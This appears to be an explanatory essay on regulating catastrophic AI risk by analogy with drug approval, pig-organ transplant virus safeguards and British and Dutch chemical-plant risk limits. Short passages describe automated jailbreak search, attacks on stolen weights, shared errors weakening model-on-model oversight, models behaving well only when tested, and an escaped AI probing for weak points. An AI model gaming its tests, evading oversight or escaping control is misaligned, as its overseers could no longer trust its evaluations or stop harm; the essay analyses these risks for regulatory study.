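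Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If the model refuses a request every time, repeating it gains nothing. But an attacker can learn from each refusal. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes research in which one language model repeatedly questioned another to find its vulnerabilities, with no human help, and often needed fewer than twenty queries. The targets included GPT-4, so the number may not apply to current models, but it shows how misleading an average failure rate can be. A safeguard could fail on every request with one peculiar wording and on no others. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests had that wording, the average failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, but anyone who discovered the wording would succeed every time.

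Monitoring accounts can make the attack harder. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends conversations with users who are planning to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. If reviewers closed every account after 100 suspicious attempts, each account would have a 0.1% chance of success in the original example, and the attacker would need 1,000 accounts to get back to 63%. That would stop many people, but it works only while the company controls the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that somebody could steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and developers sometimes release weights openly. An attacker with a private copy can make unlimited attempts without anyone seeing them.

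Catastrophic misuse also fits the other conditions badly. Attempts may be frequent enough for a company to count, but it can't wait for a series of successful mass killings to learn their rate. Successes are not independent, because an attacker who finds a way around a safeguard can tell others, and the method will probably work on every copy of the model. The damage has no limit comparable to the death of one patient, especially if a pathogen spreads from person to person. Withdrawing the model also doesn't remove information that an attacker already has.

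An attacker who got past the safeguard would still need materials, skill and a way to release the pathogen, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a disaster could therefore be far below 63%. But these obstacles are outside the model, so a developer can't establish how much protection they give by measuring how often the model refuses.

### Copies that fail together

Loss of control could come from a fault in the model itself, even without a malicious user, and every copy of the model would have the same fault. In safety engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one fault makes many copies or safeguards fail together. Patients who take the same drug differ in age, genes and medical history, so a reaction in one doesn't mean the rest will react. But copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they may all make the same mistake in similar circumstances.

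*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured this in cooperative tasks, including the card game Hanabi. Copies of a language model had to work out hidden facts about a teammate, such as which convention it was following. The table gives the results for teammates the models had some evidence about.

| Model | One copy misreads a teammate | All three would, if errors were independent | All three did |
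|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0.15% | 9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer errors, but its copies shared most of them. When one copy misread a teammate, the other two did the same about four times out of five. Anyone who assumed the errors were independent would have underestimated the chance of a joint failure by a factor of 60.

Shared faults are a problem for any safety plan in which one copy of a model checks another's work, but they do not always make an accident more likely. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If an accident happens only when both are wrong, its probability is 4% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If either error is enough to cause the accident, sharing lowers the probability from 36% to 20%. Shared faults in AI can therefore reduce the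 number of separate occasions on which something goes wrong, but many copies may go wrong on the same occasion.

Using a checker from another company helps less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

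Larger groups can fail together too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in one comparison missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would miss only 2.6%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that checking models in pairs can miss a weakness they all share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting the companies behind a multi-model system may overstate how varied its models are. This is especially dangerous when safety depends on several layers failing under different conditions.

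These studies used exam questions and card games, which differ greatly from an AI system resisting its operators. They don't measure whether models would help each other escape, and two models could both get a sum wrong without being equally willing to do that. Still, the studies give good reason not to multiply failure rates together as if each model were an independent safeguard.

Being in a trial doesn't change how a patient's liver reacts to a drug, but an AI model may pick up clues that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could encourage advanced models to behave well during tests but not in actual use. Suppose that testers run a model 100,000 times and it never tries to escape from its developer's computers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance of an attempt per run, but only under conditions like those of the test. If the model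 can tell tests from actual use, the bound may have little to do with its behaviour after release, and running another million tests of the same kind would not help. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding other methods, such as studying the model's internal workings and testing it in more realistic settings.

A system that has escaped control might also search for weak points, much as a human attacker would. It could do this without hating people, if it had a goal that its operators were preventing it from achieving. There is no obvious upper limit on the harm, and by definition the operators would be unable to stop or reverse it. The condition that a regulator can act in time could then hold only if smaller failures came first and people took them seriously. Approval before sale might also come too late if the model escaped during testing, whereas a drug that fails in trials is usually just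 not sold.

### Years with nothing to monitor

Suppose now that somebody does know the probability of a catastrophe and how many people it would kill. Monitoring would still work far worse than it does for drugs, and a standard model from insurance shows why. Carpenter uses it to describe risks from AI. Harmful events happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each has some cost. If every event kills *k* people, then

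average deaths a year = λ*k*

variance of yearly deaths = λ*k*²

The variance is therefore *k* times the average. The drug and the technology in the opening example both average 100 deaths a year, so each has a standard deviation of 10√*k*. As given earlier, this is 10 deaths for the drug, where *k* is 1, and 10,000 for the technology, where *k* is 1,000,000. The table includes an intermediate case with the same average.

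| Deaths per event | Average time between events | Standard deviation of yearly deaths | Chance of no event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 4 days | 10 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 316 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 years | 10,000 | 99.9% |

The drug would cause about 1,000 deaths in ten years, so a regulator would have about 60 to study even if doctors reported only 6% of them. A regulator monitoring the technology would almost certainly have none, but that would not show that the technology was as safe as everyone hoped. If the yearly chance of disaster were really 1 in 100, a hundred times higher, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year instead of 100. There would still be a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster, which would leave the same monitoring records.

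By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000. An AI model can have billions of conversations in a year, but treating each conversation as a trial doesn't solve the problem. If a billion conversations pass without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in a billion per conversation. People will go on to have another billion conversations, which at that rate would cause three catastrophes on average.

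The clean record may not even apply to the next billion uses. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators can combine data from thousands of patients because they all took the same product. But developers and their customers keep altering AI models by training them further or connecting them to other software, which can change how dangerous the models are. It is often unclear whether an altered model counts as a new product, or how much of the experience with the old one still applies.

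Monitoring can detect events short of catastrophe, such as failed attacks and minor acts of disobedience, and these may be very informative. But a regulator needs a theory of how they relate to catastrophe to use them. Two cases of PML in a natalizumab trial required no such theory, because they were instances of the harm the regulator wanted to prevent.

### Unknown and unimagined harms

Regulators don't know the probability of an AI catastrophe or how many people it would kill. Carpenter and Ezell think this is one of the main reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, they have established ways to measure the damage, and trials often include enough patients for ordinary statistics to work. With AI, nobody knows whether probabilities can be assigned to the harms that people have listed. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*,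 after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921.

The list itself may also be incomplete. People tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and Ezell's example is that supervisors stress-tested financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers who try to make a model misbehave have the same limitation, since they mostly look for things that somebody has already thought of. In his earlier draft, Carpenter writes that the worst possible harms may keep growing over time. The insurance model would then be wrong even if analysts had estimated it perfectly from past events.

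As a remedy, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models work out in detail how things could go wrong, such as how an AI system could take over a power grid and what range of damage would follow. War games and even novels could help. But a regulator who treated every imagined catastrophe as a reason for a ban would never approve anything, because catastrophes are easy to imagine. Carpenter notes that if an analyst assigns an infinite loss to one outcome, it may outweigh any benefit the technology could have. He and Ezell argue that regulators should not adopt the strictest response merely because somebody can describe a horrific scenario, and that they should also consider how people would respond to that scenario.

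This advice is sound, but it leaves open what a regulator should do about a scenario that is more than speculation but has no agreed probability. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules, such as requiring companies to register models and report test results. They recognise that the most severe harms may be too hard to recover from for regulators to learn by experience, and that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

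They also say that their analysis is not an impossibility result. The 1906 drug law gave the federal government no power to veto a new therapeutic drug. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and drugmakers did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. The science of drug testing developed alongside the law, and AI testing could improve in a similar way. Regulators could also detect large training runs from the computing power those runs use, which would make it easier to know who was building what. Such progress could give regulators much better information, but it would not limit how many people a single failure could kill or stop attackers from looking for weaknesses.

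Carpenter and Ezell argue that the drug framework fits AI poorly in part because AI risks may be "highly diffusive and contagious". If a harm can cross borders, a country's strict rules give it limited protection when its neighbours have weak ones. They therefore think international agreement would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines. They acknowledge that some biological products also carry a risk of infection that can spread, but note that infectious disease specialists at least know some of the warning signs to look for.

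## Has medicine regulation faced a harm that could spread beyond patients?

Animal organs are probably the best example of a medical product whose harms could spread beyond patients. Surgeons are interested in *xenotransplantation*, the transplanting of live animal cells, tissues or organs into people, because there are too few human organs. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001), 13 people a day were dying in the United States while waiting for a transplant. The patient benefits from the animal organ, but a virus in it could infect people who never agreed to the risk and, in the worst case, start an epidemic.

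Most of the worry has been about porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in pigs, the usual donors. These viruses are part of the pig's DNA and pass to its young, so keeping the animals clean can't get rid of them. Makkar, Gakhar and Rakha (2026), in *Xeno kidney*, report that pigs carry from one to more than 100 copies, depending on the breed. All pigs have PERV-A and PERV-B, which can infect human cells. Some also have PERV-C, which infects pig cells but can combine with PERV-A to form a virus that multiplies better in human cells.

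The danger to everyone else depends mostly on how many people each infected person infects. If the average is 0.5, one infected patient leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases on average, including the patient, and the outbreak dies out. If the average is 2, the number of new cases can double with each round of infection until something stops it. A mutation could turn the first kind of virus into the second. A virus has a good opportunity to mutate in transplant patients because they take drugs that weaken their immune systems.

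### The calls for a moratorium

In March 1997 the virologist Clive Patience and his colleagues announced that PERVs could infect human cells in the laboratory (Cheng 2015, *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*). That October the FDA halted every trial that used pig tissue. To resume, companies had to develop tests for the virus, use them on the tissue and the patients, and explain the finding in their consent forms. The FDA then lifted the hold one trial at a time. By January 1998 the company Diacrin was again putting pig nerve cells into patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and epilepsy, according to Seachrist, who covered a US government conference on the subject for BioWorld.

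At the conference, Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, asked the FDA to pause all such trials. He and eight co-authors made the same case in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998). Bach described xenotransplantation as immunisation in reverse, because an animal organ may help one individual while putting the population at risk, whereas a vaccine such as RotaShield harms a few individuals to protect the population. Doctors may not impose a risk on a patient without consent, and Bach thought the same should apply to a community. He was committed to xenotransplantation research but wanted it to wait until the public had taken part in the decision.

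In *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium* (1998), Sachs, Colvin and colleagues replied that local ethics boards and the FDA could already assess the risks. They considered animal organs the most promising near-term answer to the shortage of human organs, and warned that new national bodies would cause "unnecessary delays and avoidable loss of life".

Neither argument looks entirely convincing now. Local ethics boards exist mainly to protect the people in a trial, and Bach was concerned about everyone else. The claim about avoidable deaths depended on the transplants working soon, and more than 25 years later they are still experimental. But it is hard to see how the public could have given informed consent when nobody could say how large the risk was. Experts at a government workshop in July 1997 concluded that they could not determine how likely patients were to be infected. They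 still thought small, well-controlled trials were appropriate, partly because trials were a way to find out.

The FDA sided with Sachs. In Europe, *Xenotransplantation* (1999), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, warned of "major pandemics" and called for a legally binding moratorium on all clinical xenotransplantation, first in the member states and then worldwide. BioCentury's *Worried by xenotransplants* (1999) reported that Jean-François Mattei of France told the assembly the risks were "currently too high to be acceptable". The assembly could only recommend a moratorium to governments. Their ministers set up a working party, which proposed that no country should allow these transplants unless it regulated them. In 2004 the World Health Assembly urged all its members to do much the same. Canada adopted a moratorium in practice after a public consultation, and Australia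 imposed one for five years.

National bans offered limited protection. Peter Collignon, an Australian infectious disease specialist, warned that demand for organs could turn countries with weak rules into havens for dangerous procedures. From 2001, a doctor in Mexico City gave pig cells to at least 22 children with diabetes, two of them from Canada, until local authorities stopped the work under pressure from foreign scientists. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper*, count 29 sets of human procedures in 12 countries between 1995 and 2010. Nine of those countries had no national rules that met the international guidelines.

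### Safeguards for people who are not patients

The Public Health Service wrote its guideline with HIV in mind. People with HIV can pass it on for years before they feel ill, so the virus had spread widely before anyone recognised it. Ordinary pharmacovigilance often relies on a doctor noticing something odd, and so could detect a similar virus years too late.

The first safeguard is therefore the choice of animal. Breeders should raise donor pigs in closed herds, deliver the founding animals by caesarean section where possible, and test the herd and each donor for infections. They can also avoid pigs that carry PERV-C or use gene editing to inactivate PERVs, though this editing does not remove other pig viruses. Human blood serum normally destroys PERVs, but the Public Health Service noted a hypothesis that altering the pig to prevent rejection, or removing the patient's antibodies, could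 affect how easily PERVs infect the patient.

Hospitals and companies should keep records and samples from the animal and the patient for 50 years. If a recipient developed a strange illness decades later, investigators could test the old samples to find out whether the virus had come from the pig. Recipients should agree to lifelong monitoring. Neither they nor close contacts repeatedly exposed to their body fluids should give blood, and doctors should offer these contacts counselling about the risk of infection. A patient who takes natalizumab has no comparable duties, because the brain infection it can cause does not spread from the patient to other people.

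The memorandum accompanying the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation Rec(2002)… of the Committee of Ministers to member states* (2002) went further and allowed for isolating a patient in very exceptional circumstances. It acknowledged that lifelong restrictions might conflict with patients' rights to liberty, confidentiality and refusal of treatment or tests. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British charity, had already rejected this approach in 1996. Zhai (2022) recalls in *Xenotransplantation* that the Nuffield Council thought it hardly acceptable to isolate infected recipients or ask them to give up sex or having children.

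The FDA came close to banning transplants of organs from monkeys and apes. It told researchers not to submit proposals until they had enough scientific information about the risks, and said it would put any inadequate proposal on hold. But it let pig trials go ahead. Nobody could calculate the chance of an epidemic from either kind of animal, but the FDA had reason to think primates were more dangerous. They are closely related to humans, and researchers had found baboon cells carrying several viruses in people who had received baboon livers.

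### Recent transplants and the infections found

The early evidence on infection was reassuring but limited. In 1999, researchers published tests of 160 people exposed to living pig tissue and found no PERV infections. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/160, or about 1.9%. Most of them had only had their blood passed through pig tissue outside the body, so even that limit may not apply to someone who lives with a pig kidney for years. The virologist Robin Weiss warned at the time that a lack of evidence of risk did not show that there was no risk.

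Surgeons have since begun transplanting whole organs from gene-edited pigs. Tim Andrews, an American who received a pig kidney in early 2025, stayed off dialysis for a record 271 days and later became the first person to receive a human kidney after a pig one (Kuta, 2026, *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*). The first transplant in United Therapeutics' EXPAND trial took place in October 2025. *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation* (2026) describes a first group of six patients, with a safety review at each stage and lifelong follow-up. Another company, eGenesis, plans to begin a trial in 2027 with 33 patients aged 50 to 70.

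The only serious infection from a donor animal so far occurred in 2022, when the first living patient to receive a gene-edited pig heart also received porcine cytomegalovirus, a pig herpesvirus that contributed to his death. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, blames an unsuitable screening test and notes that the right methods had existed since 2016. The virus multiplies in the pig organ and does not infect human cells, so it probably posed little danger to anyone else. The case is still discouraging, because screening missed a well-known virus in a donor that must have received more attention than almost any other pig. *Xenotransplantation in Nephrology* (2026) reports that there is still no standard protocol for which pathogens to test for, how, or when.

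Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, found no evidence so far of an animal infection spreading to recipients' own tissues or to their close contacts. They still want long-term monitoring and stored samples. The group included people from both sides of the 1998 argument, though their professional association exists to promote xenotransplantation, which might make them optimistic. Jay Fishman, who led the work on infection, had signed Bach's call for a moratorium, and Megan Sykes, also an author, had signed the reply.

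### Can a patient refuse monitoring?

Volunteers in medical research can normally leave at any time. Some ethicists and surgeons think xenotransplant recipients should give up that right, at least for infection monitoring. One proposal is a "Ulysses contract", in which patients commit in advance to monitoring. Bobier, Hurst and other critics reply that the right to withdraw is fundamental. They argue that if the danger to the public is great enough to require lifelong monitoring, doctors may not be ready to do these transplants.

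Denner thinks the conflict doesn't exist in practice. Recipients need drugs and regular check-ups to keep the organ, as they would with a human one, so they will stay in touch with their doctors anyway. Those who stopped treatment would lose the organ and die, and would then be no danger to others.

That works reasonably well for hearts, but less well for other transplants. A patient whose pig kidney fails can have it removed and go back to dialysis. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* (2026) notes that patients may still need monitoring after a transplant is removed. In one trial, 14 people with diabetes received pig cells in protective capsules and took no drugs to suppress their immune systems. Such a patient could skip virus tests for years without putting the transplant at risk. Close contacts have no transplant to protect. Denner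 may be right that most recipients will cooperate, but a safeguard against an epidemic also has to work when a few don't.

### Was there a limit on the risk of an epidemic?

Regulators do not seem to have set a numerical limit. The FDA could stop a trial if the risk was "unreasonable" or if it had too little information to judge. The Council of Europe's draft allowed research only where it was "highly probable" that there was no risk to public health. The memorandum gave no figure for "highly probable", and even "95% likely to be safe" would not specify how bad the harm could be in the other 5%. The memorandum explained that the phrase meant no *foreseeable* risk and acknowledged that an unknown one was always possible.

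For treatments in routine use, the draft required adequate evidence that there was no risk to the general population. Yet the memorandum accepted a burn treatment in which technicians grow human skin on mouse cells, despite "a very small risk" of passing on a mouse retrovirus. Some risk was evidently tolerable, but nobody said how much.

A numerical risk limit would have been hard to enforce. Suppose a regulator wanted the 33-patient trial to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic. Each transplant could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 330,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would take roughly a million transplants without an epidemic. The regulator would instead have to estimate the risk in stages, from the chance that an infected pig passes screening to the chance that the virus spreads between people. Tests on pigs can help with the first stage,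 but there are hardly any data on the last. Researchers have tried to make such estimates for gain-of-function experiments, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI regulators would face the same basic difficulty. A catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model, its probability is unknown and perhaps tiny, and strict rules in one country may only move the work elsewhere. The FDA's hold in 1997 is encouraging because the agency acted on a laboratory result and did not wait for an infected patient. Bach's point about consent also applies to AI, but less well, because people who never need a transplant gain little from somebody else's pig kidney but might gain a good deal from a medicine that an AI model helped to discover.

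The practical differences mostly make AI harder to control. EXPAND started with six patients, few enough for doctors to follow for life. ChatGPT has far too many users for that, and a regulator may not know who is running a stolen model. Virologists don't have a complete list of pig viruses, but they know the main families and how to look for many of them. Viruses can evolve, but they can't study a screening test and plan a way past it, as a person trying to misuse a model might. The FDA could also halt the pig trials for months knowing that the risk would not grow much, because each new exposure required a surgeon, a hospital and a pig.

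## How do major-hazard regulators limit accidents that kill many at once?

Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has set a limit on how often an accident at a chemical plant may kill 50 people. HSE oversees workplace dangers, including those to people who live near a factory. Regulators of animal transplants never said how small the risk of an epidemic had to be.

HSE first developed its approach for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. HSE published them as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), writing that the final judgement belonged to the people who have to bear the risks, not to experts alone. Bach made a similar argument about pig organs ten years later. HSE's *Reducing risks,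 protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the dangers it regulates. That document is now in the National Archives, but HSE says on its website that the framework is unchanged and that HSE still relies on it.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. *Broadly acceptable* risks are so small that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. People put up with *tolerable* risks because they want the benefits, such as jobs or electricity, and they expect somebody to assess those risks properly and keep reducing them where practicable. HSE would rule out an activity with *unacceptable* risks, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

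HSE suggests these boundaries for individual risk, given as a yearly chance of death:

| Region | Member of the public | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable, if reduced as far as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

Drug regulators have no equivalent of the top row. By 2013 natalizumab had killed about 1 in 1,400 of the people who took it. Spread over six years of treatment, that is still more than 1 in 10,000 a year, but the FDA kept the drug on the market because it worked so well. HSE would not normally let a factory impose that risk on its neighbours, however useful its products were. The difference makes sense because a patient chooses the drug and gets the benefit, while a neighbour may have no choice and get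 little of the benefit. HSE calls its limit an equity-based criterion, meaning that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection.

Few activities come close to the upper limits. About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers were killed at work in 1999/2000, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also describes its limits as guidelines to apply with common sense. It can ban something without calculating the risk, and Britain has prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967 because nobody could control workers' exposure with confidence.

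Limits on individual risk do little to prevent catastrophes. The technology in the opening example could kill a million people at once, but each resident of a country of 50 million would face a risk of only 1 in 500,000 a year, which is in the tolerable region. If the risk were spread across the whole world's population, the technology would fall in the same region of HSE's table as a well-maintained gas boiler. HSE recognises the problem and believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely, but it does not say how many deaths would be too many.

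### How much safety must a company buy?

A company whose risks are in the tolerable region must reduce them until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). It has to make each further improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice first, regardless of their risk estimates.

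Suppose a company could fit a valve to prevent an accident that would otherwise kill ten people once every 1,000 years on average. Over the plant's 20-year life, the valve would save an expected 0.001 × 10 × 20 = 0.2 lives. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The valve is therefore worth £330,000, ignoring benefits such as avoided damage to the plant. If it costs £1 million, about three times its benefit, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But the guidance mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit for the most serious tolerable risks, and with that multiplier the company would have to spend up to £3.3 million on the valve.

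HSE acknowledged in the guidance that it was unclear how the multiplier should rise with the risk. It has since withdrawn the guidance, and in 2025 it was reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors. Companies still have a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

That duty has become controversial in the nuclear industry. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) told the British prime minister that regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. He recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. His review would replace gross disproportion with a test of whether a safety measure is proportionate, according to *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* by Burges Salmon, a law firm that had lobbied for the change. Under that test, the £1 million cost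 in the valve example might be too high.

The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations and aims to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, as NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) gives the regulator's own account. In September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications, including of risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over nuclear safety from HSE, is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

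*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a US proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the fixed limits. One radiation specialist told Brumfiel that the rule was a fair idea, but that in practice it had forced companies into ever stricter measures. The specialist also found it ambiguous, since people disagree about what is reasonable. The rule covers everyday exposure more than large accidents, but the British duty is open to the same criticisms.

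### Drawing an F-N curve

To limit accidents that kill many people at once, a regulator has to look at societal risk. An *F-N curve* shows this as a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Here is an invented chemical site with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Average frequency | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Flash fire | Once in 500 years (0.002 a year) | 2 |
| Explosion | Once in 5,000 years (0.0002 a year) | 20 |
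| Toxic gas cloud over nearby houses | Once in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year) | 200 |

All three accidents kill at least one person, so F(1) is 0.002 + 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0023 a year. F(N) excludes the fire once N reaches 3 and the explosion once N reaches 21.

| Deaths, N | Accidents that kill N or more | F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Fire, explosion, gas cloud | 0.0023 |
| 3 to 20 | Explosion, gas cloud | 0.0003 |
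| 21 to 200 | Gas cloud | 0.0001 |
| More than 200 | None | 0 |

On a graph, these figures form a staircase going down to the right. Analysts usually use logarithmic scales on both axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, because otherwise the rare accidents would be too close to zero to see.

The curve also contains the expected deaths, which are the sum of F(N) over every value of N. This works because the gas cloud counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and so on up to F(200), which is once for each of its 200 victims. For this site, the sum is

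2 × 0.0023 + 18 × 0.0003 + 180 × 0.0001 = 0.028 deaths a year

or about one death every 36 years. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths gives the same answer. But the total alone would not reveal that most of the expected deaths come from a single accident that has probably never happened.

### The British and Dutch limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames east of London, where many people lived close to oil and chemical installations. HSE investigated the danger in the 1970s, Parliament discussed its reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after the companies had made improvements. A government advisory committee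 later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

The limit therefore reflects what one government accepted in one place, where the plants already existed and closing them would have been expensive. HSE is stricter when prevention is cheap. Refusing planning permission costs much less than rebuilding a plant, so HSE advises councils against most significant new housing near a chemical plant if a typical resident's risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of the usual upper limit for the public.

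HSE warned that the societal limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Anyone applying it to AI would need a separate argument that it fits.

The invented site meets the limit because its only accident with at least 50 deaths happens once in 10,000 years. But the limit is a single point on the graph, and it would allow an accident that killed 5,000 people to happen just as often as one that killed 50. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites dealt with this by drawing a line through the point, along which the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles. Once in 5,000 years is 0.0002 a year, and 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, so the line is

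F(N) = 0.01/N

The site fails this test. The line allows accidents with 200 or more deaths at most once in 20,000 years, so the gas cloud is twice as frequent as the line permits. To pass, the company could halve the chance of a release or store less gas so that a cloud would kill no more than 100 people.

Suppose that another site follows the line exactly from 1 to 1,000 deaths and has no larger accidents. Its expected deaths are

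0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.01 × 7.485 ≈ 0.075 a year

or one death every 13 years. HSE's guidance gives a corresponding figure of 75,000 without stating the units, which fits 0.075 if HSE was counting in chances per million. The invented site has well under half that number of expected deaths and still breaks the limit, because too many of its deaths could come at once.

The Netherlands has used a much steeper line, roughly

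F(N) = 0.001/N²

for accidents that kill at least ten people. Dutch authorities have treated it as a guide value and not as an absolute limit. Along this line, the permitted frequency falls to a quarter when the number of deaths doubles.

| Accidents that kill at least | British line allows one every | Dutch line allows one every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 50 people | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
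| 100 people | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

The invented site's gas cloud is twice as frequent as the British line allows and 4,000 times as frequent as the Dutch line allows. The Dutch line is stricter partly because it starts lower and partly because the gap between the two lines widens as accidents get larger. Whether regulators should penalise large accidents so heavily is disputed.

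The British limit and the line through it are less firm than they look. Under the withdrawn guidance, HSE would not force a company to reduce a risk that was too high only on the societal measure. It asked companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily and expected bigger ones when they replaced old plant. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, note that HSE also changed the label for the top region from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high", probably for this reason. In their experience as safety consultants, companies treated the two terms as equivalent.

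HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded even the original limit, according to *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009). O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, added that there were still no widely agreed criteria for societal risk.

The limit also applies to each site separately, so it does not cap the total risk to the country. If all 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit, Britain could expect an accident that killed 50 or more people about every three and a half years. Most sites must be far safer than the limit requires. Risks also add up within a site, and the limit covers all of a site's possible accidents together. Stanley and colleagues therefore recommend that companies hold each accident to a tenth of the limit, assuming that a site may have about ten of similar size.

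### Splitting an accident into steps

Nobody could have observed that a gas cloud happens once in 10,000 years at a site that has existed for 30. Engineers calculate such figures by *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which they split an accident into steps and combine the probability of each. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at every point where a safeguard could work or fail. This is the path through the tree that leads to the invented site's gas cloud:

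| Step | Probability | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe starts to leak | 1 in 10 each year | Once in 10 years |
| The automatic valve fails to close | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Workers fail to close the pipe by hand | 1 in 2 | Once in 2,000 years |
| The wind blows the gas towards the houses | 1 in 5 | Once in 10,000 years |

The other branches end with less harm. In 99 of every 100 leaks, for example, the automatic valve closes and the accident stops there. The company can estimate the first two steps from maintenance records, even though it has never seen the whole accident. For a complicated safeguard, engineers may also draw a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

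An assessment can go wrong at the third step. On an ordinary day, workers might fail to close the pipe only once in 20 attempts. But a power cut that disables the automatic valve could also leave the workers in the dark, making them more likely to fail. This would be a common-cause failure, like the errors that copies of an AI model share. An engineer who used 1 in 20 for that step would estimate one gas cloud in 100,000 years instead of one in 10,000, and the site would appear to meet the British line comfortably.

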